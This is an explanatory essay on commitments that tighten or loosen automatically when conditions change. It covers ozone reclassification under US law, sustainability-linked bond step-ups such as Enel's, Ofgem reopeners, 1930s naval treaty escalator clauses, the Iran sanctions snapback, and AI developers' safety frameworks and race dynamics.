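# Commitments that tighten automatically when market or capability conditions change

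## What a self-tightening commitment is and how it works

A self-tightening commitment is a promise that becomes stricter when a condition named in advance comes true, without anyone negotiating a new agreement. Such clauses appear in contracts, treaties, tax laws and product standards, and more recently in the safety policies of companies that build the most capable AI systems. The condition, called the trigger, can be almost anything observable, such as a missed deadline, a level of pollution or a competitor's new product.

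### The parts of a clause

For example, *Classifications and attainment dates*, a section of the U.S. Code on air pollution, sorts areas with too much ozone into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme, and sets a deadline for each class to meet the national air standard. An area in one of the three lowest classes that misses its deadline "shall be reclassified by operation of law" into a higher class, where the state has heavier duties.

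The starting requirement is set by the area's present class. Under the table Congress enacted in 1990, a Marginal area had an ozone reading of 0.121 to 0.138 parts per million and three years to comply, while a Moderate area had a reading of up to 0.160 and six years. The trigger is a missed deadline. The measurement is a "design value", a single figure for the area's ozone. The Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has six months after the deadline to determine from that figure whether the area met the standard. If it did not, the area moves to the next class up, or to the class that fits its current reading if that is higher (short of Extreme).

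Reclassification "by operation of law" is automatic only in its last step. Once the Administrator finds that an area has failed, the area moves to the stricter class without a further vote or order. But the section has no provision for an Administrator who makes no finding. The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, is therefore that the area stays in its old class, and the six-month deadline is the only pressure to make a finding.

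There are also ways to delay or avoid the tightening. A state that has kept to its own clean-up plan, and had no more than one breach of the limit in the preceding year, can apply for a one-year extension, at most twice. A neighbouring section exempts states from some of the consequences if they can show that foreign emissions caused the failure. Congress can always override a clause, meaning cancel, postpone or rewrite it when it is due to take effect.

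Reclassification is an unusual penalty because the higher class brings a later deadline as well as heavier duties. A state may even request it, and the Administrator must then agree. EPA acknowledged in *State Implementation Plan Submittal Deadlines and Implementation Requirements* (2025) that a state can have little time between reclassification and its next deadline, and that some deadlines for the new class may already have passed. Someone then has to set new deadlines manually.

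### Kinds of clause

Several sorts of clause change an obligation midway, and only some of them tighten it.

| Clause | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Requirements move in one direction only, and each step becomes the new minimum. | A dairy that cuts its waste water below the legal limit must stay at the lower level. |
| Escalation | A set amount or formula changes the obligation as a measured quantity changes, up or down. | A warehouse's rent follows the consumer price index each January. |
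| Reopener | The parties must renegotiate, with no fixed result. | If diesel passes two euros a litre, the haulier and the supermarket meet within 30 days to discuss rates. |
| Snapback | Suspended restrictions return unless someone decides to stop them. | A factory's old night curfew returns 30 days after a noise complaint unless the council votes to keep it off. |
| Release | The commitment loosens when a condition comes true. | A trawler owner keeps to a short season unless boats from the next port fish all winter. |
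| Matching | One party's level of safety follows that of its competitors. | A coach firm gives its drivers at least as much rest as the strictest of its three rivals. |

Usage varies from field to field. The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* describes a version from trade agreements: a country that has promised to allow 30 percent foreign ownership of its companies, and later chooses to allow 40, cannot go back below 40. This ratchet locks in fewer restrictions, so ratchets do not always make rules stricter. The law firm CMS applies the same name to a promise in the EU's trade agreement with Canada that works more like matching, under which each side treats the other's service suppliers no less favourably than a third country's. The sample wording in USLegal's *Reopening Clause Law and Legal Definition* comes from labour contracts. If wage controls block an agreed raise, the parties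 return to "good faith negotiations", and the clause does not settle what raise they will end up with. Ratchets tied to the promiser's own results have a weakness, because good performance leads to a harder requirement later. Economists call the resulting incentive to hold back the ratchet effect.

A tax that rises by a set amount every January follows a fixed schedule. There is no measurement to dispute, but the tax rises even in a slump. A conditional trigger responds to events, but someone has to measure them honestly. The ozone clause combines the two by fixing a date in advance and then applying a test.

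An automatic response also differs from a duty to reconsider, which has a poor record. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 American initiatives under which officials were supposed to revisit existing rules. More than half dropped out when the researchers checked whether anyone had carried them out and changed a substantive rule. Six of the dropouts were promises of a review every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Only five programmes both revisited their rules and gathered new evidence to do so. The search was informal, so these numbers are not a failure rate for regulation in general. The best of the five, the EPA's five-yearly review of its air standards, ran behind schedule, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. The reviews did change many standards, but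 they made some more lenient, which a duty to reconsider allows because it does not set the direction of change.

### Why people bind themselves in advance

People write the response down early because they expect that the next government, or the same board in a bad quarter, will want to relax it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem arises even for a policymaker with good intentions, sound information and unchanging goals. In one of their examples, society is better off if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the best course is to build dams and levees. People foresee this and build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though it made the sensible choice at each step.

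In the formal version, a government that decides afresh each period takes earlier private decisions as given, so its calculation omits the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. The omission is harmless only if that effect is zero or if changes in today's behaviour do not affect welfare now or later.

A self-tightening commitment is a binding rule that requires different actions in different circumstances. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) distinguishes this kind of rule, such as capping flood relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood, from one that requires the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period"). The paper also gives the example of a bank whose capital, the owners' stake, has run low. Supervisors who are free to choose may announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of assets, then back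 down because of the cost when one does. Bankers who expect this will let their capital fall. A trigger that forces supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to stay well above the threshold. Since a 1991 law, American supervisors have had to respond in specified ways when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds.

Buol and Vaughan also make a case for discretion. A rule written in advance cannot anticipate everything, and an official who is independent and known for keeping promises may not need one. Where a rule is necessary, it binds only as far as its author cannot undo it. For flood relief, Buol and Vaughan suggest a constitutional amendment, which is much more binding than a policy that a company's own board can amend.

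### Two competitors

Competition adds a temptation unrelated to weak resolve. Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop a product carefully or carelessly. The figures are profits, with Company A's first.

| | Company B careful | Company B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company A careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more by being careless whatever B does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 2 instead of 1 if B is careless. B has the same incentive, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to be careful whatever B does, B still does best by being careless and now gets 4, while A drops from 2 to 1.

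Suppose instead that A promises to be careful only if B is. If a court could enforce that promise, and B had to move first where A could see, B would get 3 for care and 2 for carelessness, so B would choose care. Without the court, the promise is weak, because A can wait until B has been careful and then get 4 by being careless.

Repeated interaction can enforce a commitment without a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that players who meet again can use each move to reward or punish earlier ones. Suppose both companies are careful until one lapses, after which both are careless for good. The company that lapses first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If it values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, cheating leaves it no better off as long as *d* is at least one half. If the rival takes *n* rounds to detect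 the lapse and react, the company gains 1 in each of those rounds, and it is deterred only if *d* to the power *n* is at least one half. With *d* at 0.9, the arrangement works with a lag of six rounds but fails at seven.

These payoffs leave out the possibility that a disaster hits both companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that possibility. Two firms choose how fast to raise the capability of their technology, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits permanently. The outcome depends on the size of that risk, the rate *α* at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, the rate *β* at which its rival's progress lowers it, and the speed *g* of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Lasting restraint is not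 an equilibrium if the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and all-out racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these thresholds both are possible, and a firm cannot get from racing to restraint by slowing down on its own. In one worked case, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing too, and 0.3396 by holding back until the rival draws level. The leader therefore races, although holding back would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5 percent.

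The threat that any departure will start a race can keep firms restrained. Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms keep new models private for a while before release. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. At high levels, it survives however long the delay is, because the head start isn't worth the danger of a race.

Rivals may respond a little when one AI lab commits alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that adopts the slower pace that would suit all labs, and finds that the others slow part of the way, which gives the industry part of the benefit. The model also suggests that the choice of response matters a great deal. Imposing a 25 percent safety share on every lab cuts the risk under racing from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, whereas coordination cuts it to 4.1 percent. These percentages depend on the model's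 assumptions, but the reason for the gap is general enough. A rule that requires more safety work but doesn't limit speed leaves each lab with as much to gain from speeding up as before.

### The same event as a reason to tighten or to loosen

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached. By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a safety framework for their most capable models, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer tightens security, limits deployment and monitors use in real time if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical,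 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer generally runs the tests and judges the results itself. Thresholds differ between companies and are often hard to compare or audit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that weaker thresholds at one company pressure others to match them.

Now suppose a rival releases a model that crosses such a threshold with poor safeguards. The world has become more dangerous, which is a reason for every developer to take more care. Care has also become more expensive, because each extra month of testing now costs customers and position. A developer could have written either of these clauses in advance:

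- If a competitor's model crosses the threshold without adequate safeguards, we will double the length of our safety tests.
- If a competitor's model crosses the threshold without adequate safeguards, we may halve the length of our safety tests.

The trigger and the measurement are identical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a loosening clause with conditions, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

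Developers also have arguments for loosening that don't depend on lost sales. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contends that if careful developers pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), argued that once a rival has created a serious risk, one more poorly guarded model adds little to it. Every developer can make that argument, and if all of them act on it, their combined addition is no longer small. Governments could reason similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who fear falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

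Fudenberg and Koh's model contains the same reversal. When two firms are level with each other and slightly ahead of safety research, and the risk is high enough to support restraint, both do best to pause until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance, they do better to keep racing, because the wait would be long and the danger would persist throughout it. A trigger set at "capability has outrun safety" would fire in both situations, even though racing is in the firms' own interest in the second.

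Evidence on how people behave in such a position is thin. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a Safe move, which gained one step, and an Unsafe move, which gained one and a half steps and more money but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make Unsafe more likely, but the evidence for this was weaker. After rounds in which both had played Safe, the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Both patterns come from exploratory analysis. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses, and players took no fewer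 risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. An Unsafe move could harm the opponent only by overtaking them, so the game included the disadvantage of caution but not the shared danger.

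## Contracts that reopen or charge more when a target is missed

A sustainability-linked bond is a loan from investors with an interest rate that depends on whether the borrower meets a stated target, usually for carbon emissions. The borrower can spend the money on anything. If it misses the target, an escalation clause typically raises the interest rate until the bond matures, while the target stays the same.

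*Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) counts 441 sustainability-linked bonds, worth $193.1 billion, issued between December 2018 and June 2022. The Italian electricity company Enel sold its first in 2019 and became the largest corporate issuer. It missed a target in 2023, which makes it the best test of how a clause that charges more for a missed target works in practice.

### From target to higher interest

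The indicator in the affected Enel bonds is the carbon intensity of power generation. Enel calculates it by dividing the greenhouse gases from burning fuel in its own power stations by the electricity and heat the group produces. In its *Statement on KPI#1* for 2025, the company says that it measures fuel use with meters, that staff check the readings against purchase records, and that carbon credits do not count.

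The target was 148 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Enel had announced it to investors in its November 2020 business plan, months before selling the first bond that used it. The indicator had to be at or below the target on the observation date, 31 December 2023. An outside verifier then checks the result, as KPMG did for the 2022 figures.

An Enel announcement reproduced by FinancialReports gives the terms of a 2022 bond. If the figure is too high, the interest rate rises by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) from the first interest period after the verifier's report is published. Bondholders do not have to vote, and nobody has to judge whether Enel tried hard enough. But Enel compiles the figures itself, and the increase cannot start until the report is out.

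### Enel's missed target

| Year | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Target for that year (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 214 | none |
| 2021 | 225 | none |
| 2022 | 229 | none |
| 2023 | 160 | 148 |
| 2024 | 101 | 140 |
| 2025 | 97 | 130 |

Enel blamed the missed target on the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to its *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024), Italy's grid operator, acting under a government decree, required the company's coal plants to run as much as possible until the end of September 2023. Enel's subsidiary had wanted to shut another coal plant in June 2021, but Spain delayed the closure until the end of 2023. Enel maintained that it would otherwise have finished well below 148 grams, but it accepted the higher interest rate.

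Enel's indicator also improved for reasons that did little for the climate. Part of the 2023 fall came from selling the company's Russian business. A measure based on what a company owns improves when it sells its dirtiest plants, but GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) pointed out that the sale "does not mean those fossil-burning plants will close".

Energy Connects reported in *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* that the step-up applied to ten bonds, worth 5.75 billion euros and 4.75 billion dollars. The extra 25 basis points cost Enel about 14.4 million euros plus 11.9 million dollars a year. The investment firm TwentyFour Asset Management, in *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*, put the total over the bonds' remaining life at about 83 million euros. Some of Enel's bank loans had the same target, and BNN Bloomberg (2024)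 reported that the rate on more than $26 billion of its debt depended on that target.

Meeting the target by building cleaner plants would have cost Enel far more than the extra interest on the bonds. Its power stations emitted 32.7 million tonnes in 2023. At 160 grams per kilowatt-hour, they generated about 204 billion kilowatt-hours, so the 12-gram miss was roughly 2.5 million tonnes. If coal power emits about 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, Enel would have had to replace about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours of coal power. That would take about 1.2 gigawatts of wind and solar plants running at a quarter of their maximum output on average. In its *Sustainability-Linked Financing Framework* (2024), Enel planned to add 13.4 gigawatts of renewables over three years for 12.1 billion euros, which is about 0.9 billion euros per gigawatt. At that price, closing the gap would have cost around 1.1 billion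 euros, about 13 times the extra interest.

This comparison exaggerates the net cost of compliance, since wind farms earn money for decades. Enel also could not have met the target in 2023 just by spending more, because governments were ordering it to burn coal. Even so, a company is unlikely to make an investment of that size just to avoid paying 83 million euros.

Enel's carbon intensity fell to 101 grams the next year, but under the usual terms the interest rate stays higher even if the borrower reaches the target late. The borrower therefore has nothing more to gain or lose on that bond. The pensions magazine IPE reported one investor's concern that misses like Enel's might weaken issuers' motivation.

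In February 2025, Enel sold a three-year bond with a carbon intensity target of 130 grams for that year and a separate target for green investment. Enel's carbon intensity was 101 grams in 2024, so it could have risen by more than a quarter without missing the target. The target therefore required no improvement, though it still offered some protection against a relapse, since intensity had risen in both 2021 and 2022.

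### Late dates, early repayment and easy targets

A borrower that wants the sustainability-linked label without much risk of paying more can weaken the penalty clause in several ways. Ul Haq and Doumbia looked for two of them in 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021 (*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, 2022).

A late observation date reduces the penalty for missing a target because fewer interest payments remain at the higher rate. For step-ups, where the borrower pays more if it misses the target, the date fell on average 57 percent of the way through the bond's life. For step-downs, where the borrower pays less if it succeeds and benefits from an early date, the average was 36 percent. On a ten-year bond of 1 billion euros with a 25-basis-point step-up, moving the date from 36 to 57 percent cuts the maximum penalty from 16 million euros to about 10.7 million. Enel's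 bond maturing in November 2025 had about one year of higher interest left after the verifier's report, which cost the company about 3.1 million euros on 1.25 billion borrowed.

The sample contained only 19 step-downs, which weakens the comparison. When Ul Haq and Doumbia controlled for the features of both the bond and its issuer, the gap narrowed to 13 percentage points and the sample shrank to 80 penalties. The sample sizes in their other analyses suggest that only one of those 80 was a step-down. Their finding that companies with higher past emissions chose later dates is more convincing, although it rests on just 60 bonds.

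The other loophole is early repayment. A borrower that expects to miss its target can pay off the bond just before the higher rate starts, or soon after. About 65 percent of the sustainability-linked bonds allowed early repayment, compared with 23 percent of corporate green bonds (whose proceeds must go to environmental projects) and 12 percent of ordinary corporate bonds. Most of these options don't help a borrower avoid the penalty, either because they apply only in the last three months or because the borrower must compensate investors for all the interest they would lose. Ul Haq and Doumbia excluded those and were left with 40 bonds, or 19 percent of the sample, that a borrower could repay early to avoid the penalty.

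About a third of the step-up bonds with a usable early repayment option could first be repaid in the six months after the observation date, more than in any other half-year. Fewer than half required the company to pay extra for repaying early with the target unmet, and the average charge was a one-off 15.4 basis points. Companies with weak credit ratings were much more likely to include an early repayment option, though they may have wanted it for ordinary financial reasons. Ul Haq and Doumbia could not see whether any company used the option to escape a penalty, because the market was too young.

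Penalties also tend to be small and rather arbitrary. About 60 percent of the bonds with only step-up penalties had a total step-up of exactly 25 basis points, regardless of the company or target.

Kölbel and Lambillon examined whether borrowers could profit from sustainability-linked bonds even if they missed their targets. They matched 145 of these bonds with conventional bonds from the same issuers. The linked bonds paid 9 basis points less interest on average, which was not statistically significant. After adjusting for credit risk and interest rates, the difference was 21.5 basis points and significant. They estimated that the average issuer saved $7.1 million by choosing a linked bond and would owe at most $4.1 million for missing its target, so it would gain at least $3 million even if it did nothing about its emissions.

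Other researchers dispute this result. Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, argues that linked and ordinary bonds from the same borrower should carry the same yield, and that they do. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, object that the matching ignores the value of the possible step-up. Investors may accept a lower starting rate in return for the chance of extra interest later, in which case the lower rate is not a free benefit to the borrower. As a stricter test, Berrada and colleagues calculated what each bond would be worth if the borrower were certain to miss its target and pay the penalty, and found that 36 percent of bonds sold for more than that.

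The discount may also have been temporary. Kölbel and Lambillon found a saving of 31 basis points on bonds issued in 2021 and no significant saving in the first half of 2022. According to Berrada and colleagues' summary, *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) put the difference at only 1 or 2 basis points when investors later traded the bonds among themselves. Some borrowers probably profited from the label whether or not they met their targets, mostly during the boom of 2021.

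It is harder to establish whether issuers systematically choose easy targets, because an outsider would need to know what each company would have done without the target. Ul Haq and Doumbia left the question out of their study. Berrada and colleagues cite research by Aleszczyk and Loumioti, who found that investors generally overpay for bonds with unambitious goals. If so, issuers have little market incentive to choose harder goals.

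### Reopeners in British energy regulation

Enel's step-up uses a formula to set the new interest rate once the verifier has confirmed the carbon figure, whereas a reopener leaves the new terms to be settled later. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, uses both methods in its price controls, which limit how much the local monopolies that own gas pipes and electricity wires can collect from customers over several years.

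Some parts of a price control adjust automatically by formula, as when allowed revenue rises with an inflation index. Reopeners deal with costs that were too uncertain to estimate at the start, such as new security requirements or a change in climate policy. The company's licence lists the subjects on which Ofgem can revisit the settlement. For most reopeners, the company applies during a set window, with evidence of what it needs to spend and why. Many also have a size threshold, usually a percentage of the company's yearly revenue, so that small surprises do not trigger applications. Ofgem can start some reopeners itself. In either case, it consults and then decides whether to change the allowance and by how much.

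Suppose a network company has yearly revenue of £400 million and a threshold of 1 percent, or £4 million. If new security rules cost it £3 million, it would have to manage within its existing allowance. If they cost £10 million, it could apply for more, and Ofgem might allow the full amount, £6 million, or nothing. A formula that passed security spending straight on to customers would be quicker and more predictable, but customers would also pay for any waste. The reopener lets Ofgem examine the spending first, but this causes delay and argument.

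A network company has a strong reason to apply for a reopener when its costs rise and little reason to report that they have fallen. If only the company could apply, allowances would tend to rise, so Ofgem's own power to reopen them protects customers. A safety commitment that only the company making it could reopen would be biased in the company's favour in the same way.

Ofgem's version is also stronger than a duty to renegotiate, because Ofgem can impose a result, subject to legal challenge. Under a duty to renegotiate, the old terms usually stay in force if the parties fail to agree. A contract without a regulator would need an arbitrator or a fallback formula to do the same as Ofgem.

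### A counterparty who gains from enforcement

Bondholders gain when a borrower misses its target, because the borrower then owes them more money, whereas the officials who enforce the American ozone rules gain nothing from finding that an area has missed its deadline. On the day Enel told investors about the increase, one of its affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the link, according to Energy Connects. Greece's Public Power Corporation had missed a target in 2022 on 775 million euros of notes, and S&P Global (2023) reported that the 50-basis-point step-up would cost it about 4 million euros a year. Neither borrower could simply drop its obligation when energy policy changed. Commercial partners can have a similar stake in AI contracts, as Microsoft did in the clause on artificial general intelligence in its agreement with OpenAI.

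However, bondholders' interests differ from the public's. Bondholders are paid more when the company misses its target, so they want accurate measurement and prompt payment but have no financial reason to want emissions to fall. People harmed by the emissions are not parties to the contract and cannot object if the borrower and lenders agree on weak terms. InvestmentNews, in *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*, described clauses that let companies adjust their targets after selling the bond. A borrower can also issue ordinary bonds the next time it needs money.

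A company can also choose to pay the penalty rather than meet the target. In Berrada and colleagues' model, a borrower works toward its target only if the extra interest is large enough relative to the cost of reaching it. Their evidence from real companies is more encouraging than the size of the penalties would suggest. After selling a linked bond, issuers cut their carbon intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster than companies that had not sold one, against an average yearly cut of about 6 percent. Berrada and colleagues take this as a sign that the incentive works for the average issuer. But companies that already planned to cut emissions had the most reason to sell these bonds, and comparing trends before and after the sale does not rule out that explanation. Fear of embarrassment could also matter more than the interest rate, since missing a target in a bond contract attracts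 attention that missing a corporate pledge might not.

A larger step-up would be harder for borrowers to ignore. By the rough estimate above, the increase on Enel's ten bonds would have needed to be about 3.4 percentage points, rather than 0.25, to match the cost of building enough clean power. But borrowers might respond to a larger penalty by weakening other terms. In Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample, each additional 0.25 percentage points of penalty was associated with an observation date that fell later by about a tenth of the bond's life.

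## Arms agreements: the naval treaties of the 1930s and the Iran sanctions snapback

Enel's interest rate rose because Enel missed its own target. Governments have also written clauses that depend on a rival's actions, in agreements that no court could enforce. Two naval treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 let their parties build more or larger warships if another country did so. Resolution 2231, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in 2015, lifted sanctions on Iran and provided for reimposing them if Iran broke its nuclear commitments.

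### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

In 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed at Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* of 1930 added limits on smaller warships for the United States, the British Empire and Japan. For example, the United States and the British Commonwealth could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers at the end of 1936, and Japan could have 105,500. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so either could build smaller warships freely while the other three powers could not.

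Article 21 dealt with that risk by letting a party exceed its own limits if it believed that new building by an outside power materially affected its national security. The party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship. Diplomats called this the escalator clause, and it could only loosen the limits. It set no threshold for outside building, and the party that wanted more ships alone decided whether that building justified them.

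Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, defended this arrangement when a senator questioned him about it. According to the Manawatu Standard's *Naval Strengths* (1930), he said a government would have to "get up and say that its security is menaced", and he expected public opinion to stop any country from doing so lightly.

That restraint lasted about six years. In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit, as the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported. It would otherwise have had to scrap them, according to a State Department telegram. The United States then claimed the same increase, "very reluctantly", and Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines. Article 21 allowed a proportionate increase only in destroyers, the category Britain had named, and Japan's share was about 28,000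 tons. American and Japanese officials were still exchanging notes on 30 December, the day before the limits expired, according to the document list in the State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

Britain's complaint about countries outside the treaty therefore raised the permitted tonnage of all three parties. This did little damage, because the ships were old and the treaty was due to expire within months.

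### A gun limit that depended on Japan

Japan wanted the right to a navy as large as the American or British one, instead of the existing ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. When the others refused, it left the conference meant to produce the next treaty. Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that the remaining countries could either give up or negotiate whatever treaty was still possible. Britain, France and the United States signed one in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each ship but not the total size of a navy.

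The new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, down from the 16-inch guns allowed by the Washington treaty. If any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would be 16 inches. Japan could have preserved the lower limit by accepting that one provision without joining the rest of the treaty, but its inaction alone would raise the limit.

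In January 1937, Britain tried to persuade Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit. According to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, by the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, Britain planned to argue that every other major naval power had accepted the limit and that a refusal might bring down the whole treaty system. Hull noted in a later telegram that Japan objected to any limit on the type of ship without a limit on numbers. Japan gave its final refusal on 27 March, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1937). The limit then rose to 16 inches without a meeting or a vote.

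The change came too late for Britain. The historian Matthew Wright (2018) explains on the website Navy General Board that the British had to order the guns for their 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japan had not yet answered, so Britain ordered three more ships with 14-inch guns, besides the two it was already building. The United States was on a different schedule and could switch its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns. A country that intends to refuse can therefore gain by answering late, because rivals that respect the lower limit have to keep ordering equipment that meets it.

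### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The automatic rule covered only guns. To build battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the parties had to use Article 25, which applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it proposed to do and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep any departures to a minimum. If they had not agreed otherwise within three months of the first notice, each party could ignore the limits on size and guns until the treaty ended in 1942.

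Unlike Article 21, this article required evidence of an actual ship, and the treaty powers did not have it. Japan had no duty to report what it was building, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a shipyard. A State Department telegram of December 1936 reported talk among naval attachés in Tokyo of Japanese battleships as large as 50,000 tons. In February 1938 Britain asked Japan for information and assurances. Japan refused both this request and talks on new limits, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard 1938). The Press Association's *Naval Force* reported the reason given in Japanese naval circles, that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy.

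In private, the treaty powers admitted how little they knew. At a meeting in London, a French diplomat read out a statement that his government had been unable to establish whether Japan was building such ships, and Johnson sent the text to Washington in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. On 8 March, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach. He would have preferred to use Article 26, which let a party change its building programme for the year if it believed that new circumstances affected its security.

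The governments used Article 25 anyway, treating Japan's silence as evidence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept the reports of oversized ships. Britain gave the same reason in its formal notice, published on 1 April, and the American notice was similar.

The reports were correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. But a navy that was building nothing unusual might also have refused to answer, if only to hide its weakness, and the limits would then have loosened for no good reason. The inference did put some pressure on Japan to disclose its plans. According to Johnson's telegram, the Japanese ambassador asked which assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials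 wanted Japan to state that it was not building or planning ships outside the limits, disclose its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and promise to give warning before any change, but Japan never gave these assurances.

The United States also had its own reasons for wanting larger ships. Wright describes American plans for faster battleships, which were under consideration by late 1937. The first sketches came to just over 49,000 tons. Hull at first wanted no upper limit, but the British and French wanted one. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reported their arguments in April 1938. France feared that without a limit its continental neighbours would build more, perhaps in smaller classes of ship too. British officials thought that "any reasonable limit, even a high one" was better than none. Britain hoped for about 40,000 tons, partly because its home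 dockyards could not take ships more than 110 feet wide.

In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit his government could accept. When the British kept pressing for less, he replied that the choice was between that figure and "complete freedom" for each power. On 30 June the three governments signed the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938), which set the limit at 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on. Germany accepted the same limit on 30 June in a separate agreement with Britain, and Italy joined the protocol in December.

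Since the limits would lapse if talks failed, the country that least wanted a limit had the strongest bargaining position. The new figure had little to do with the ships that had triggered the process. Hull said it came from a "careful study of our needs", and it was at least 15,000 tons less than the Yamato's tonnage.

### Would stricter treaties have lasted?

The argument for these clauses is that governments would have rejected or abandoned a rigid treaty. Davis argued that the Washington treaty had ended because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible one "may be more enduring". The 1936 treaty gave governments no general right to withdraw before it expired, so without Article 25 a government alarmed by Japan would have had to accept the disadvantage or violate the treaty. AI developers defend their release clauses on similar grounds.

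The 1938 talks support this defence to some extent. The United States wanted no limit when they began but eventually accepted one. Britain promised not to build above 40,000 tons for the time being and asked other European navies to do the same. The rule on guns also did some good. Wright reports that Britain proposed the 14-inch limit and that it was unpopular in Washington, where naval planners distrusted Japan. The fallback to 16 inches made the limit easier for the Americans to accept, and Britain built five battleships within the 14-inch limit.

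The 1930 treaty already had an escape clause, but Japan still refused to renew it. Japan objected to the ratio between the navies, which Article 21 preserved by making any increases proportionate. The later limit of 45,000 tons did not restrain anyone very much either. The United States designed its Iowa class to use all of it, and Britain's docks would have kept its ships smaller in any case. War broke out 14 months after the protocol, and the 1936 treaty let any party at war suspend its obligations. The release clauses probably helped to get the treaty signed and kept some limit in place for another year, but they did little to slow the building of battleships.

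### How Resolution 2231 reversed the default

In 2015 Iran made a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Among other things, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep a stock of no more than 300 kilograms. In return, the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back, as each of the Council's five permanent members can do. Resolution 2231 got round the veto by changing the question on which the Council would vote:

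1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint. To pass, the resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.
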